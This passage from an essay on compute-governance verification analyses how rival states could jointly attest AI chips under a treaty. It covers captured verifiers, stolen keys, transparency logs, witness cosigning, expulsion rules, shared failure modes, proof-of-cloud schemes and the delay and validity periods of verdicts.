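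A government can also capture a verifier with a secret legal order. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) describes an order that required Apple to keep the ability to read customers' iCloud accounts. The British government refused to acknowledge the order for almost two years, until a tribunal confirmed it on 19 November 2026. According to the judges in the case, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), when Apple brought a claim in early 2025, the government wanted even the claim's existence kept secret. The tribunal refused, but it later held part of the hearing on the order without Apple in the room.

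That order had nothing to do with attestation, but a similar one could require a verifier's contractor to pass certain chips and say nothing, so the other members couldn't count on a warning. An annual declaration that the contractor had received no such order would be weak evidence, because the contractor might have to sign it even if it had received one.

A better protection is to make the order impossible to carry out secretly. Apple's disputed feature kept the encryption keys on customers' own devices, so Apple could not read the accounts. A verifier could similarly keep its signing key in a secure processor that signs only the results of published software, so that a false verdict would require a visible change to the software. Governments can still make companies give up this protection. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain after receiving the order, although customers could see that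 it was gone.

### Stolen signing keys

A thief who copies a verifier's signing key can issue verdicts in its name from anywhere, without disrupting the real verifier or alerting its operator. Signing keys do get stolen, although Deshpande and colleagues assume that a verifier's won't be. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) mentions hackers who stole the master keys of certificate authorities such as DigiNotar and Comodo and used them to impersonate popular websites.

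Under the voting rule, a stolen key gives the thief one vote, the same as a captured verifier. But the theft can also make an honest verifier appear to have equivocated. If the verifier signs a rejection of a chip and the thief uses the stolen key to sign an acceptance, the two signatures seem to prove that the verifier equivocated, but they prove only that the same key signed both.

A shared log of verdicts helps expose forgeries. If the relying party counts only verdicts in the log, the thief has to post the forgery where the real verifier can see it. The verifier should therefore watch the log for verdicts it never issued.

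Changing keys regularly limits how long a thief can use a stolen one. The Confidential Computing Consortium recommends periodic rotation and requires it after a suspected or actual compromise. If verifiers change keys every three months, a stolen key works for three months at most, provided the theft doesn't also expose the next key. Each change requires updating the table of keys in every chip that checks verdicts. Rotation doesn't help if somebody controls the verifier itself, because that person gets the new key too.

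### Records and audits

Besides rotation, the Consortium's governance requirements include tamper-evident logs of a verifier's policies, keys and decisions, in which any later alteration would show. The logs must record who approved or applied each policy change and which policy the verifier used for each decision. The verifier must be able to prove that it applied the correct and current policy at all times.

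These are sensible rules for states to copy. From the log, an investigator could find out that an official added a flawed firmware version to the approved list on a Friday night, and that 400 chips passed under that policy before Monday. But the rules assume that the tenant who writes the policy wants the verifier to work properly. When a government writes the policy for its own verifier, the log may show only that the government followed its own bad policy.

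The Consortium comes closest to addressing the problem of rival states in a note about cloud companies. If a cloud company runs the verifier and acts maliciously, customers may not be fully protected. The suggested remedies are a separate verifier that the company doesn't control, a decentralised service, or close and continuous auditing. The requirements don't cover verifiers that check one another's verdicts.

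Verifiers can also attest to one another. Deshpande and colleagues recommend that any two verifiers do this before exchanging attestation messages. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334) also lets the device being checked request attestation from the verifier before sending it sensitive evidence. A host state could then confirm that a rival's verifier runs software that deletes reports after use. This is one of the few defences that address leaks, though the rival's secure hardware would have to resist its own government.

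*TrustMee* (2026) describes a verifier that runs the checking code for each type of hardware in an isolated component and reports the component's hash. If an attacker swaps the component, the hash changes, and a policy that requires the right hash will reject the result. The design can't detect a mistake in a component that everyone approved, or a false endorsement from a compromised trusted party. Attestation therefore wouldn't expose a flaw that a government slipped into the code before everyone approved it.

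Other members can test a verifier's verdicts by re-appraising a random sample of reports. This adds little if every verifier already appraises every report, because a false verdict will usually differ from the others and be noticed at once. It is important if the states save work by sending each report to only some of the verifiers. Suppose a captured verifier signs one false verdict a day among 5,000, and other members recheck a random 5%. They have a 5% chance of catching a false verdict on any one day, but a 79% chance of catching at least one within 30 days.

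Each member should choose its sample privately, after the verdicts are in, so that the captured verifier can't find out which chips will be checked and appraise only those honestly. This means storing the reports until then, which gives them more time to leak.

Rechecking verdicts shows which are false, but not whether bribery or a software bug caused the errors. A pattern in the errors may help distinguish the two. Suppose two states own equal numbers of chips, and the audits find ten unexplained acceptances, all for the same state. If the errors were independent and equally likely for every chip, the chance of all ten favouring that state would be about 1 in 1,000. A bug that affects only that state's firmware could produce the same pattern, so the auditors would have to rule one out before inferring bribery.

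### Transparency logs and their witnesses

The shared log of verdicts is one proposed defence, but whoever runs the log could be captured too. Most experience with this problem comes from website certificates. In Certificate Transparency, certificate authorities submit the certificates they issue to public logs, and monitors search the logs for improperly issued ones. This makes bad certificates much harder to hide, though it doesn't prevent them. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) gives the example of Symantec, an authority whose improper certificates turned up in the logs.

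Each log is a Merkle tree. The log hashes its entries, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one root hash remains, which it signs. Altering any entry changes the root. To prove that a tree of 5,000 verdicts includes a particular one, the log supplies at most 13 hashes, or 416 bytes.

A dishonest log operator can still cheat in two ways. It can sign a promise to include an entry and then omit it. (Operators typically have up to 24 hours to add it.) It can also keep two trees, and show the host one that contains an acceptance and the rival one that doesn't. Each state can check that nobody has removed anything from the tree it sees, but neither learns of the other tree unless they compare roots.

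Treitz used an automated prover to find out when the system can blame the right party. Ordinary Certificate Transparency can do this only if the log is honest. An extension that Google runs for Chrome removes the need for that assumption. Chrome users who opt in send the logs' promises to a Google monitor, which checks that the logs kept them. An academic proposal in which parties compare their views of the log still requires the log to be honest.

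The relying party could refuse to count a verdict until it has proof that the verdict is in the log, instead of accepting a promise to include it. Browsers skip this check because it would be slow and would tell the log which sites people visit. A treaty body doesn't have this privacy problem, since everyone already knows which chips it is asking about.

Witnesses can protect against a log that keeps two conflicting trees. Each witness stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only after the log proves that the new tree contains everything in the old one, so an honest witness won't sign two incompatible histories. If the relying party requires enough signatures that any two groups of witnesses meeting the requirement share an honest member, the log can't get both trees accepted.

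*Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, from transparency.dev, explains that witnesses don't judge the entries in a log. In a firmware log, for example, a witness can't tell whether an entry is legitimate. A captured verifier's false acceptance would pass every witness's checks as long as the log recorded it properly, so the other states still have to read the log and replay suspicious verdicts.

### Witness cosigning with thousands of members

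Syta and colleagues designed a system called CoSi in which witnesses sign each statement before anyone accepts it. This suits a chip that needs a joint verdict to keep running. The host could block the chip from consulting a log, but the chip can check attached signatures offline.

The authority that issues the statement leads the process, and the witnesses form a tree below it:

1. The leader announces a new round, and the announcement spreads down the tree.
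2. Each witness picks a secret random number and makes a public commitment to it. The commitments travel back up the tree, and each witness combines its own with those from below.
3. The leader hashes the combined commitment together with the statement, and sends the result down as a challenge.
4. Each witness computes a response from the challenge, its random number and its private key. The responses combine on the way up into one signature.

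The signature takes less than 100 bytes when nearly all the witnesses take part. It records which ones were missing, so the recipient can apply any rule it likes about which witnesses must have signed. Syta and colleagues suggest dividing the witnesses into geopolitical regions, each with its own threshold, and requiring a certain number of regions to meet theirs. Witnesses could also sign twice, once when they have seen a statement and again when they have validated it. A treaty could use the second signature for re-appraisal.

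In tests, 8,192 witnesses jointly produced a signature in slightly over two seconds on average. The largest test had 33,825 witnesses. The tests simulated the witnesses on at most 32 physical machines, with a round-trip delay of 200 milliseconds to imitate a worldwide network. Collecting separate signatures was faster for small groups but became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. A group of seven states could therefore attach a list of signatures instead of using CoSi's tree.

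Adding CoSi to an existing Certificate Transparency log took 315 lines of code and less than a week of work by one person. The witnesses have to communicate before each signature, so the method works best for batches, such as one signature per round for a whole fleet. They also have to restrict who can join, or an attacker could enrol hundreds of fake witnesses.

Current deployments are far smaller than the tests. The first ready-made production policy from Sigsum, an open-source logging project, has two logs and three witnesses. Rudberg (2026), in *Named policies for Sigsum*, acknowledges as a weakness that the three companies running the witnesses have the same parent company. States could make the same mistake if they count verifiers without checking who funds them.

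According to transparency.dev, Google's TrustFabric team has placed 15 small witness devices with custodians. The site acknowledges that the network needs support from more independent organisations. Google also runs witnesses for development and staging, and says its production witness is still being prepared.

The biggest planned use is in Chrome. The IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2025) specifies a certificate that combines the authority's signature on its own log with signatures from other parties that check the log. In *Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like*, DeBlasio (2026) says Chrome will require a standalone certificate to carry the authority's signature and one from a mirror, which is a different organisation's full copy of the log. In *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*, Clements (2026) planned tests from July 2026 and a production launch in 2027.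 Chrome would expect each test mirror to be online at least 99% of the time.

This will bring cosigning to a huge number of users, but it requires only two signers, and one company decides which signers count. None of these deployments uses rival governments as witnesses.

### Removing a member

When the evidence against a verifier is strong enough, the others will want to expel it. Certificate Transparency offers no model for this, because it leaves punishment to other parties, and the Consortium's requirements don't cover expulsion. States would probably have to write their own rules.

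The first step could be to automatically suspend any key that has signed both an acceptance and a rejection of the same report at the same stage of a dispute. Anyone can check the signatures, so no vote is necessary. The suspension should apply to the key and not the member, because a thief may have signed one of the two verdicts. A reserve verifier would take the member's seat during the investigation, and a member whose key turned out to be stolen could return with a new one.

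Most cases will be less clear and will need a vote. Whether the accused verifier should take part depends on how the states count votes. If expulsion takes five votes in favour, it makes no difference whether the accused votes against or is excluded. If expulsion takes two-thirds of the members entitled to vote, including the accused raises the requirement from four of six to five of seven. A unanimity rule would have to exclude the accused, which could otherwise veto its own expulsion.

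Suppose the accused belongs to bloc B, and B's other verifier supports it. That leaves five possible votes for expulsion, two from A and three from the neutrals. All five must agree if the accused can vote, but one neutral may dissent if it can't. Excluding the accused from the vote is the better rule, because otherwise one captured neutral could protect a captured verifier in B.

But A and the neutrals could then expel B's verifiers one by one and pass whatever they liked. To prevent this, an expulsion should remove the verifier but leave the seat with its bloc. B would nominate a replacement from a different government or agency, and the reserve, also from B, would serve until the replacement was ready. A false accusation would then cause B some embarrassment without reducing its share of the votes.

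The states also have to decide what to do with the expelled verifier's earlier verdicts. Sigsum never changes a policy after releasing it, so a proof that passed once keeps passing under the same policy. This helps people who check old software, but in a treaty record it would keep a captured verifier's acceptances valid.

A recount is fairer. The treaty body would go back to the last date it had good reason to trust the verifier, such as when the verifier last passed an audit, and remove the votes it had cast since then. Under 5-of-7, a chip with six or seven acceptances would still have at least five, but a chip with exactly five, including the expelled verifier's, would drop to four, and the reserve would appraise its stored report.

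If the expelled verifier accepted everything and the other six each wrongly refused 2% of good chips, only about 28 good chips in 5,000 would need this second look. Chips that failed because the expelled verifier rejected them should also get a second look. The treaty body should recount any permissions to run that are still valid, but expired ones don't need a recount.

The recount also requires a record of which verifiers voted. FROST signatures don't provide one, so states that relied on them alone would have to appraise every chip from the doubtful period again.

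## Weaknesses that all the verifiers share

Audits expose a captured verifier because its verdicts differ from the others'. If all the verifiers make the same mistake, their verdicts agree, so nobody has a reason to investigate. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, a single fault that makes several parts of a system fail at once.

Verifiers in different states all depend on the chipmaker for endorsements, reference values and revocation lists, and they may well run the same open-source program. The toolkit described in Secret Network's *Trust Model*, for example, relies on root keys from Intel and AMD and on the keys with which NVIDIA's cloud verifier signs its results. If several governments each installed this toolkit, they would nearly always reach the same verdict, even when it was wrong.

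### What shared errors do to the odds

Suppose each verifier wrongly accepts a bad chip 1% of the time, as before, but a tenth of those errors affect all five verifiers at once. Shared errors then pass 0.1% of bad chips under any voting rule. The other 0.9% remain independent, so under a 3-of-5 rule the chance that a bad chip passes is about

0.001 + 10 × 0.009³ ≈ 0.00101

or 1 in 1,000. That is about a hundred times the figure for fully independent verifiers, and nearly all of it comes from the first term. Stricter rules such as 5-of-5 or 5-of-7 can't get below 1 in 1,000 either, because a shared error wins every vote.

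The one-tenth share is invented, but much smaller shares also matter. If 1% of the errors are shared, about one bad chip in 9,000 passes, which is still eleven times as many as if all errors were independent. Independent errors let through as many bad chips as shared ones only when the shared portion falls to about one error in a thousand.

Even these figures are too optimistic, because a cheating state doesn't choose its chips at random. If it finds a flaw in the software that the verifiers share, it can exploit that flaw on every chip in every round. Honest errors are also correlated. If the manufacturer publishes a wrong reference value for a firmware version, all five verifiers will simultaneously reject every chip that runs it.

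| What the verifiers share | How it could fail them all | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker's root key | Whoever obtains it can certify fake chips | Recording each chip's own key on delivery |
| Reference values | The official firmware has a hidden flaw | Separate study of the firmware |
| Revocation list | The chipmaker is slow to revoke a stolen key | Each state's own list of suspect chips |
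| Appraisal software | A bug makes it accept a malformed report | Separately written programs |
| The chip's report | The report is false | Evidence from outside the chip |

The chipmaker's keys are a weakness even if nobody steals them. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* speculates that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root key material for every processor they ship, so a secret legal order could force them to hand over the keys of particular machines. One government could then deceive all the verifiers without controlling any of them.

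### Separately written programs

To address the weakness of shared software, each state could write its own. Engineers have long hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail on different inputs, so that a majority vote would nearly always be right.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

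Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the cases, about ten times the number expected if they had failed independently. On two of those cases, eight programs failed.

Their counts also imply that a 3-of-5 majority vote among randomly picked programs would have been wrong about 10 times in a million, compared with about 700 times for an average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have been wrong about once in 600 million. Voting would therefore have cut the error rate by a factor of about 70, which is well worth having, but far less than the factor of more than 400,000 expected from independent failures.

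Algirdas Avižienis and colleagues at UCLA, who had promoted the method, objected that the problem was too small, the testing too limited and the development process too loose. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only whether failures were independent, and had never concluded that the method was useless. They seem to have been right on the question of independence, and there is a good theoretical reason for their result.

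Eckhardt and Lee set it out in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. Two teams that never communicate will both fail on a random input with probability

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is above zero whenever some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of chip reports have an odd format that half of all programmers handle wrongly, and nobody gets anything else wrong. A program then fails on an average of 1 report in 200. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 1 report in 40,000, but the real figure is 1 in 400.

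*Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended this to teams that deliberately use different methods. A covariance replaces the variance, and it can be small or even negative if inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. States should therefore require different programming languages and certificate libraries, not only different programmers. All the teams would still work from NVIDIA's description of its report format, so a mistake in that description could reach every program.

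In *TrustMee*, the verifier runs its checking code in an isolated component, and the attester supplies that code or a reference to it. Isolating the code addresses a weakness in today's verifiers, which load a separate plug-in for each type of hardware, so a bug in one plug-in can compromise the whole verifier. But if five states run the component that came with the evidence, they all depend on the same program. *TrustMee* also assumes that the hardware's attestation is sound, which is reasonable for a cloud customer but not for a treaty.

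Each verdict includes the hash of the checking code, so a relying party could see when five acceptances all came from one component, and could require acceptances from at least two different components. This would be a weak test of independence, since recompiling the same program with small changes also gives a new hash.

### Reference values from one manufacturer

States could also gather reference values separately. One might download drivers through an ordinary customer account, another might measure the firmware on chips it bought itself, and they could all compare results. This would expose a manufacturer that gave one verifier different values, but not a flaw in the official firmware, because every state would collect the same hash of the flawed code.

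A state can't judge the firmware itself without knowing what the code does. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google publishes the firmware for the protected virtual machines in its cloud and signs the measurements, but it doesn't publish the source code, and outsiders can't reproduce the build. They can confirm that a machine runs Google's firmware, but would have to reverse-engineer it to learn whether it is safe.

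An agreement could require the chipmaker to let engineers from each state read the source code and build the firmware themselves at a guarded site. Each state would then have its own hash of the firmware and its own assessment of the code. NVIDIA would presumably resist, and an intelligence agency that found a flaw might prefer to keep it secret for its own use.

Revocation is easier to divide among the states. Each can keep its own list of suspect chips alongside the manufacturer's and refuse the chips on it. But under most voting rules, a state that is the only one to suspect a chip will be outvoted, so its list won't have much effect unless it shares its reasons with the others.

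### When the evidence is false

All these measures help verifiers to appraise a report correctly, but even a correct appraisal gives the wrong answer if the report is false. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers forged attestations that passed the standard checks. Any number of honest verifiers could have accepted such a forgery, even if they used separate software and separate reference values.

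*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the company Automata had already deployed its attestation checks on 11 blockchain networks, with many other projects building on them. All the projects that admitted machines on those checks alone shared the same weakness. Every network that published a response either already vetted its operators by other means or started to.

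Chipmakers don't promise to stop an attacker who can open the machine. Cloud customers can accept this because they trust the cloud company to keep strangers out. Under a treaty, however, the attacker that matters most is the host state. Its rivals suspect it of cheating, and it owns the building or can demand entry.

Adding a different kind of evidence helps more here than adding verifiers. In the earlier example, moving from 3-of-5 to 5-of-7 leaves the chance of passing a bad chip at about 1 in 1,000. If inspectors or power sensors caught half of the bad chips that all the verifiers missed, the chance would fall to about 1 in 2,000, even with only five verifiers. Better sensors would lower it further.

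### Where the machine is and who holds it

One such kind of evidence concerns custody, which an ordinary attestation doesn't cover. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach's *Mind the Gap* uses the term "proof of cloud" for cryptographic proof that a machine belongs to a known data-centre operator. This relies on trusting that operator to keep attackers away from the hardware.

Google already offers a simple version of this check. According to Flashbots, a research company that works on the Ethereum blockchain, Google publishes a registry of the processors in its cloud. A verifier takes the processor's identifier from the evidence and looks it up with a single request. The registry covers only Google's machines, and the verifier has to trust Google about its own hardware.

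Intel's version, called Platform Ownership Endorsement, would work for any hosting company. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* explains the steps:

1. The hosting company records the permanent identifier of every processor it buys.
2. When a server first starts, it creates a platform identity. A statement signed by Intel ties this identity to the processors inside.
3. The company signs an endorsement saying that the server with this identity is part of its fleet.
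4. The server includes the identity in its evidence, and the verifier looks for a matching endorsement.

If the company sells the server, it resets the machine, which creates a new identity and makes the old endorsement useless. But a thief can skip the reset. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a dishonest operator could move an endorsed machine elsewhere, where it would keep passing verification until the endorsement expired or the operator updated its records. Intel had published the specification but not the tools when *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* assessed it.

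*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more thorough scheme, tested on Google Cloud. It compares two records of the server's start-up software, one vouched for by the processor's manufacturer and the other by the data centre's owner through a separate security chip. The processor's evidence also contains a hash of the security chip's key. A cheat who pairs a processor in a basement with a security chip in a real data centre should therefore produce records that don't match, and time limits on the answers make a long relay noticeable. The scheme can also check the software that manages the virtual machines, which Intel's endorsement doesn't cover. Flashbots concedes that the scheme needs features that many cloud companies don't offer.

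Outside companies are beginning to take part. DigiCert (2026), an American certificate authority, announced in June that it would act as a third-party root of trust for protected workloads on Google Cloud. This separates the verifier from the cloud company, but one American court could give orders to both.

For a treaty, the main weakness of all these schemes is that they rely on the operator's endorsement. If a ministry runs the data centre, the ministry is only vouching for itself. A private operator is not much better if the host state can compel it. The schemes also mostly cover the server's main processor, so NVIDIA's GPUs would need an equivalent. They could still stop a smuggler from passing off a stolen server as part of an inspected site, provided that a joint inspectorate issued the endorsements instead of the operator.

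### The Proof of Cloud alliance

Proof of Cloud, the small civilian version of joint inspection mentioned earlier, is an alliance of companies that run protected servers. Secret Network announced in October 2025 that it was launching the alliance with Phala, Near, Oasis, Nillion and others. The members check the locations of one another's servers and keep a registry of the machines they have verified.

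zkVerify (2025), a member, describes the first official ceremony, held at the Ethereum conference Devconnect. Several members took part live, sent the machines random challenges, verified the attestations and compared hashes of the results. The ceremony covered five machines at two European hosting companies, OVH and Leaseweb, with a sixth to follow.

The voting rule is unclear. zkVerify says that "several members" check and sign each entry, and that no group can approve one alone. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* says that a group of independent members "must all sign off". iExec names ten other members, so "several" might mean three signatures out of eleven, while "all" might mean eleven, or everyone in some smaller group. The difference is important because, if all eleven had to sign, any one company could keep a competitor's machines off the list. Proof of Cloud's website files include a charter,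 but it is labelled draft version 0.1.

The software applies a separate rule when a machine later requests proof that it is registered. According to Proof of Cloud's *Confidential VM Quote Processing Server*, the server checks the machine's attestation, looks for its identifier on the list of approved hardware, and signs a token. By default, one server signs alone, and the operator has to switch on joint signing. So even if several members approved the machine, the token may carry only one signature.

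The lists of approved and revoked machines are both built into the software. If five members run the same build and the alliance revokes a machine, each server will keep approving that machine until its operator installs a newer build. Whoever prepares the build could also add an approved machine for all members at once. All the servers also use Intel's own library to check Intel attestations.

When *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reviewed the alliance, only the lowest of its three planned levels was running, and that level relies on human witnesses. The second would use cryptographic checks like those of Rezabek and colleagues, and the third would monitor machines continuously. The review found no public way to search the registry, though Secret Network's *Attestation Verification Commands* describes a working command that checks whether a given machine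 is listed.

States could copy the basic arrangement, in which several parties with their own interests send witnesses to see the hardware. The alliance's record is too short and too small to show that this arrangement withstands a determined cheat. The alliance's members also share an interest in making their industry look trustworthy, so a ceremony among them is a much easier test than one between the United States and China.

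### Processors from rival blocs

Another remedy, which Aarne and Petrie suggest for chips that enforce agreements, is to use redundant processors from rival blocs, so that neither side has to trust hardware made only by the other. For attestation, each server might contain one security processor from each bloc, and a report would count only if both processors had signed it.

If the server is in A's territory, B should assume that A's processor will sign whatever A wants. All of B's assurance then comes from its own processor, which sits in a building that A controls. That processor protects B against a backdoor in A's supply chain, but A still has physical access, so either the enclosure has to resist A's engineers or B's inspectors have to keep returning to check it.

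A, conversely, worries that B's processor will spy or will refuse to sign during a crisis. A could limit the spying by having its own processor inspect everything that B's sends out. Refusal is harder to prevent, because requiring both signatures gives each processor a veto. Adding a third processor from a neutral country and requiring any two signatures would remove the veto, but A would then need to win over only the neutral country to get two signatures.

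The processors might also contain the same licensed circuit designs or come from the same factory, despite their different labels. More importantly, both would observe the same AI chip. If that chip misreported what it was computing, both processors could sign the false report even if neither had been compromised. To detect this, they would need their own ways of observing the chip, such as separate measurements of its memory or network traffic.

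### Doing without chips that both sides trust

Some researchers think that states should give up on mutually trusted chips. A manufacturer can hide a backdoor that even a microscope may miss, and nobody can reliably prove that a complex chip has none. Researchers in nuclear arms control have worked for about thirty years on electronics that both sides could trust to inspect warheads, and have succeeded only with very simple devices.

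The alternative is for each side to trust only its own computers, and for both to inspect the simple parts that connect them. One design works roughly as follows:

1. Passive optical splitters copy the traffic that enters and leaves a group of AI servers. They contain no software, so inspectors from both sides can take them apart.
2. The rival's device hashes the copied traffic. Only the hashes leave the building, and the host computes them too, to make sure that the device sends nothing else.
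3. Later the rival picks some of the hashes at random. The host has to produce the original data inside a sealed facility on its own territory.
4. Computers belonging to each side repeat the work there and compare the results. The rival learns only whether the data matched and followed the rules.

The host commits to the data before it knows which parts the rival will pick, so it can't prepare a clean version of only those parts. If 3,000 randomly chosen pieces all check out, the rival can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the total is false, however large the data centre is.

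This design addresses the shared weakness more directly than extra verifiers do, because the rival has its own record of the traffic, and a chip that gave false reports would have to produce traffic that was still consistent when someone else repeated the computation. The design could also work with existing AI chips, without changes by NVIDIA.

This system has several problems too, and as a whole it is still only a design. AI computations can give slightly different answers when the hardware adds numbers in a different order, so the host would have to record enough detail for an exact repeat. Data might leave by radio or along the power cables without passing a splitter. The two sides' checking computers could share a flaw, just as verifiers can, unless they used different parts and different code. Guards or cameras would also have to watch the equipment.

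I think there is a strong case against relying on mutually trusted chips at the most sensitive sites, but attestation is still useful. States could use it to appraise every declared chip, which needs little new equipment, and install splitters at randomly selected sites. A host that forged its chips' reports would then risk exposure by a method that doesn't depend on those reports.

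## Delay and running cost

Appraisal takes the computers about two seconds per chip. Each state has to pay for its own verifier, and most of the money goes on people who keep it running and deal with its refusals.

### Where the time goes

When several verifiers appraise the same report, the delay is the time to produce the evidence, send messages between the parties, appraise the report, sign the verdicts and wait for enough of them to arrive.

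In *EnclaveX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) timed evidence generation and appraisal together by attesting a server with an NVIDIA H200 GPU and Intel processors 100 times. The verdict arrived 1.16 seconds after the start of the process on average (standard deviation 0.03 seconds). The verifier ran on the same machine, so the figure excludes long-distance network delay. The team also skipped unrecognised GPU measurements and, because the machine was a pre-production model, one check on the processor's evidence. A complete appraisal would probably take a little longer.

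Appraisal takes little computation. A report from an NVIDIA GPU contains 64 measurement records, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, and a computer can compare 64 hashes in far less than a millisecond. Most of the 1.16 seconds is therefore probably spent producing the evidence and passing it between programs. If so, extra verifiers add little delay, because the chip produces the evidence only once.

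A network round trip between Washington and Beijing takes at least 110 milliseconds, because the cities are about 11,000 km apart and light covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond. Real cables are longer than the direct distance and routers add delay, so 200 milliseconds is a fair estimate.

Signing adds little delay if each verifier signs its own verdict. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) reports January tests of an optimised program in which one signature with ML-DSA, the quantum-resistant standard, took about 0.5 milliseconds. A 3-of-5 threshold signature took 5.8 milliseconds, and larger groups took longer, up to 60 milliseconds with 32 signers. These figures are for the fastest of three configurations, and the slowest took up to 194 milliseconds.

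When signers are in different capitals, exchanging messages takes much longer than computing the signature. *TALUS* (2026), another threshold version of ML-DSA, needs only a few milliseconds of computing per signature. It predicts that one or two network round trips will account for most of the delay, but doesn't measure them. Threshold ML-DSA has to discard some attempts and start again, but TALUS does this before there is a message to sign, so the retries don't delay the verdict. FROST, the threshold method for today's signatures, can likewise run the first of its two rounds in advance. *From TS-SUF-2 to TS-SUF-4* (2026) benchmarks FROST and its variants with and without this advance round, but on a single laptop, so its results exclude the network delay between signers.

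The table adds up the delay for one chip when the verifiers sign separately.

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the verifiers' random values for the nonce | 0.2 s | Estimate: one long round trip |
| Send the nonce to the chip and get the report back | 0.2 s | Estimate: one long round trip |
| Produce and appraise the evidence | 1.16 s | Measured by Schambach and colleagues |
| Send the report to the verifiers and get the verdicts back | 0.2 s | Estimate: one long round trip |
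| Sign the verdicts | under 0.001 s | Measured for ML-DSA |
| Total, before any wait for slow verifiers | about 1.8 s | |

A threshold signature would add one or two more round trips, bringing the total to a little over two seconds.

### Waiting for enough verdicts

The relying party can send the report to all the verifiers at once. A k-of-n rule then takes as long as the k-th fastest reply, if all the verifiers accept. For example, if five verifiers accept after 40, 80, 120, 200 and 900 milliseconds, a 3-of-5 rule takes 120 milliseconds.

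| Arrangement | Time to a joint verdict |
|---|---|
| 3-of-5, in parallel | 120 ms |
| 4-of-5, in parallel | 200 ms |
| 5-of-5, in parallel | 900 ms |
| Chain of all five | 1,340 ms |

In a chain, each verifier starts only when the one before it has finished, so if each link takes as long as that verifier's direct reply, the total delay is 40 + 80 + 120 + 200 + 900 = 1,340 milliseconds. Cutting the slowest reply from 900 to 300 milliseconds reduces the chain's delay to 740 and the wait for unanimity to 300, but the wait for 3-of-5 agreement stays at 120.

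In divided appraisal, the component verifiers work in parallel, but the lead verifier still has to wait for the slowest of them because each component has only one verifier. Unanimity has the same weakness.

### Work that can't start without a verdict

A two-second delay makes no difference to a treaty record that needs one verdict per chip per day. Even a delay of several hours would do no harm, as long as the verifiers had established when the chip signed its report.

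Delay matters more when a job has to wait for attestation, as some already do. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode, which encrypts data in use, release their session keys only after attestation passes. Requiring a joint verdict at this point would add perhaps a second. That would hardly matter at the start of a month-long training run, but a customer who rents a GPU for 20 seconds at a time would notice it.

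Outages cost far more than brief delays. If 10,000 GPUs, each renting for $3 an hour, are waiting to start a training run, a two-second delay wastes about $17 of computing, while a six-hour outage wastes $180,000.

The voting rule strongly affects how often this happens. If each of five verifiers is offline for nine hours a year, and no two are offline at once, a unanimity rule is out of action for 45 hours a year, while a 3-of-5 rule is never out of action. In practice some outages will overlap, for instance when two verifiers rent servers from the same cloud company, but a unanimity rule will still be out of action for much longer.

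Confidential mode may slow the work more than the verdicts do. Schambach and colleagues ran a small language model on the H200 with the mode on and off, and reported a throughput overhead of 35% to 63%. The overhead was lowest when the GPU handled many requests together, because the mode mainly slows traffic between the GPU and the main processor. If a treaty required only signed reports, the host might be able to leave the mode off. If the states wanted it on everywhere, the lost computing would probably cost the host more than all the verifiers combined.

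### How long a verdict stays valid

The verifiers can make each verdict valid for a fixed period, so a chip doesn't have to wait for a new one each time it does something. If the chip requests the next verdict ten minutes before the old one expires, it can keep working during the two-second delay or a short outage.

A longer validity period saves work but gives a cheating host more time. The states also need a grace period, during which a chip may keep running after its verdict expires if the verifiers are unreachable. Say a verdict is valid for V hours after the report and the grace period is G hours. A host that installs forbidden firmware just after a report and then stops answering has up to V + G hours before it faces any consequence.

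| Practice | Benefit | Longest window for an undetected change |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict valid for 1 hour | Starting point for comparison | 1 hour |
| Verdict valid for 24 hours | 96% fewer appraisals | 24 hours |
| 1 hour, plus 6 hours' grace | Chips survive a six-hour outage | 7 hours |
| 1-hour verdict cached for a second relying party | No second appraisal | 1 hour |

A cached verdict also does not reflect later revocations. If NVIDIA revokes a stolen key at 10:05, a verdict from 10:00 still looks good at 10:55. The relying party should check its own copy of the revocation list before using a cached verdict. This check takes almost no time.

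Grace periods are easy to abuse because the host controls the cables and could stage a six-hour outage every week. One remedy is to limit each site to a yearly allowance of, say, 24 hours, and to give no grace to a chip whose last report the verifiers rejected. When a verifier has been offline, it can record this in the shared log, and the states can choose not to count those hours against the site's allowance.

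The windows in the table apply to a change that is still in place at the next report. A host that expects hourly reports on the hour could restart a chip with forbidden firmware at five past, use it for 50 minutes, and restore the approved version before the next report, which would then not show the change. The states can make reports unpredictable by sending the nonces at random times. If the nonces average one an hour and none affects the timing of the next, a 50-minute change has a 43% chance of going undetected. Ten such changes have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of all going undetected.

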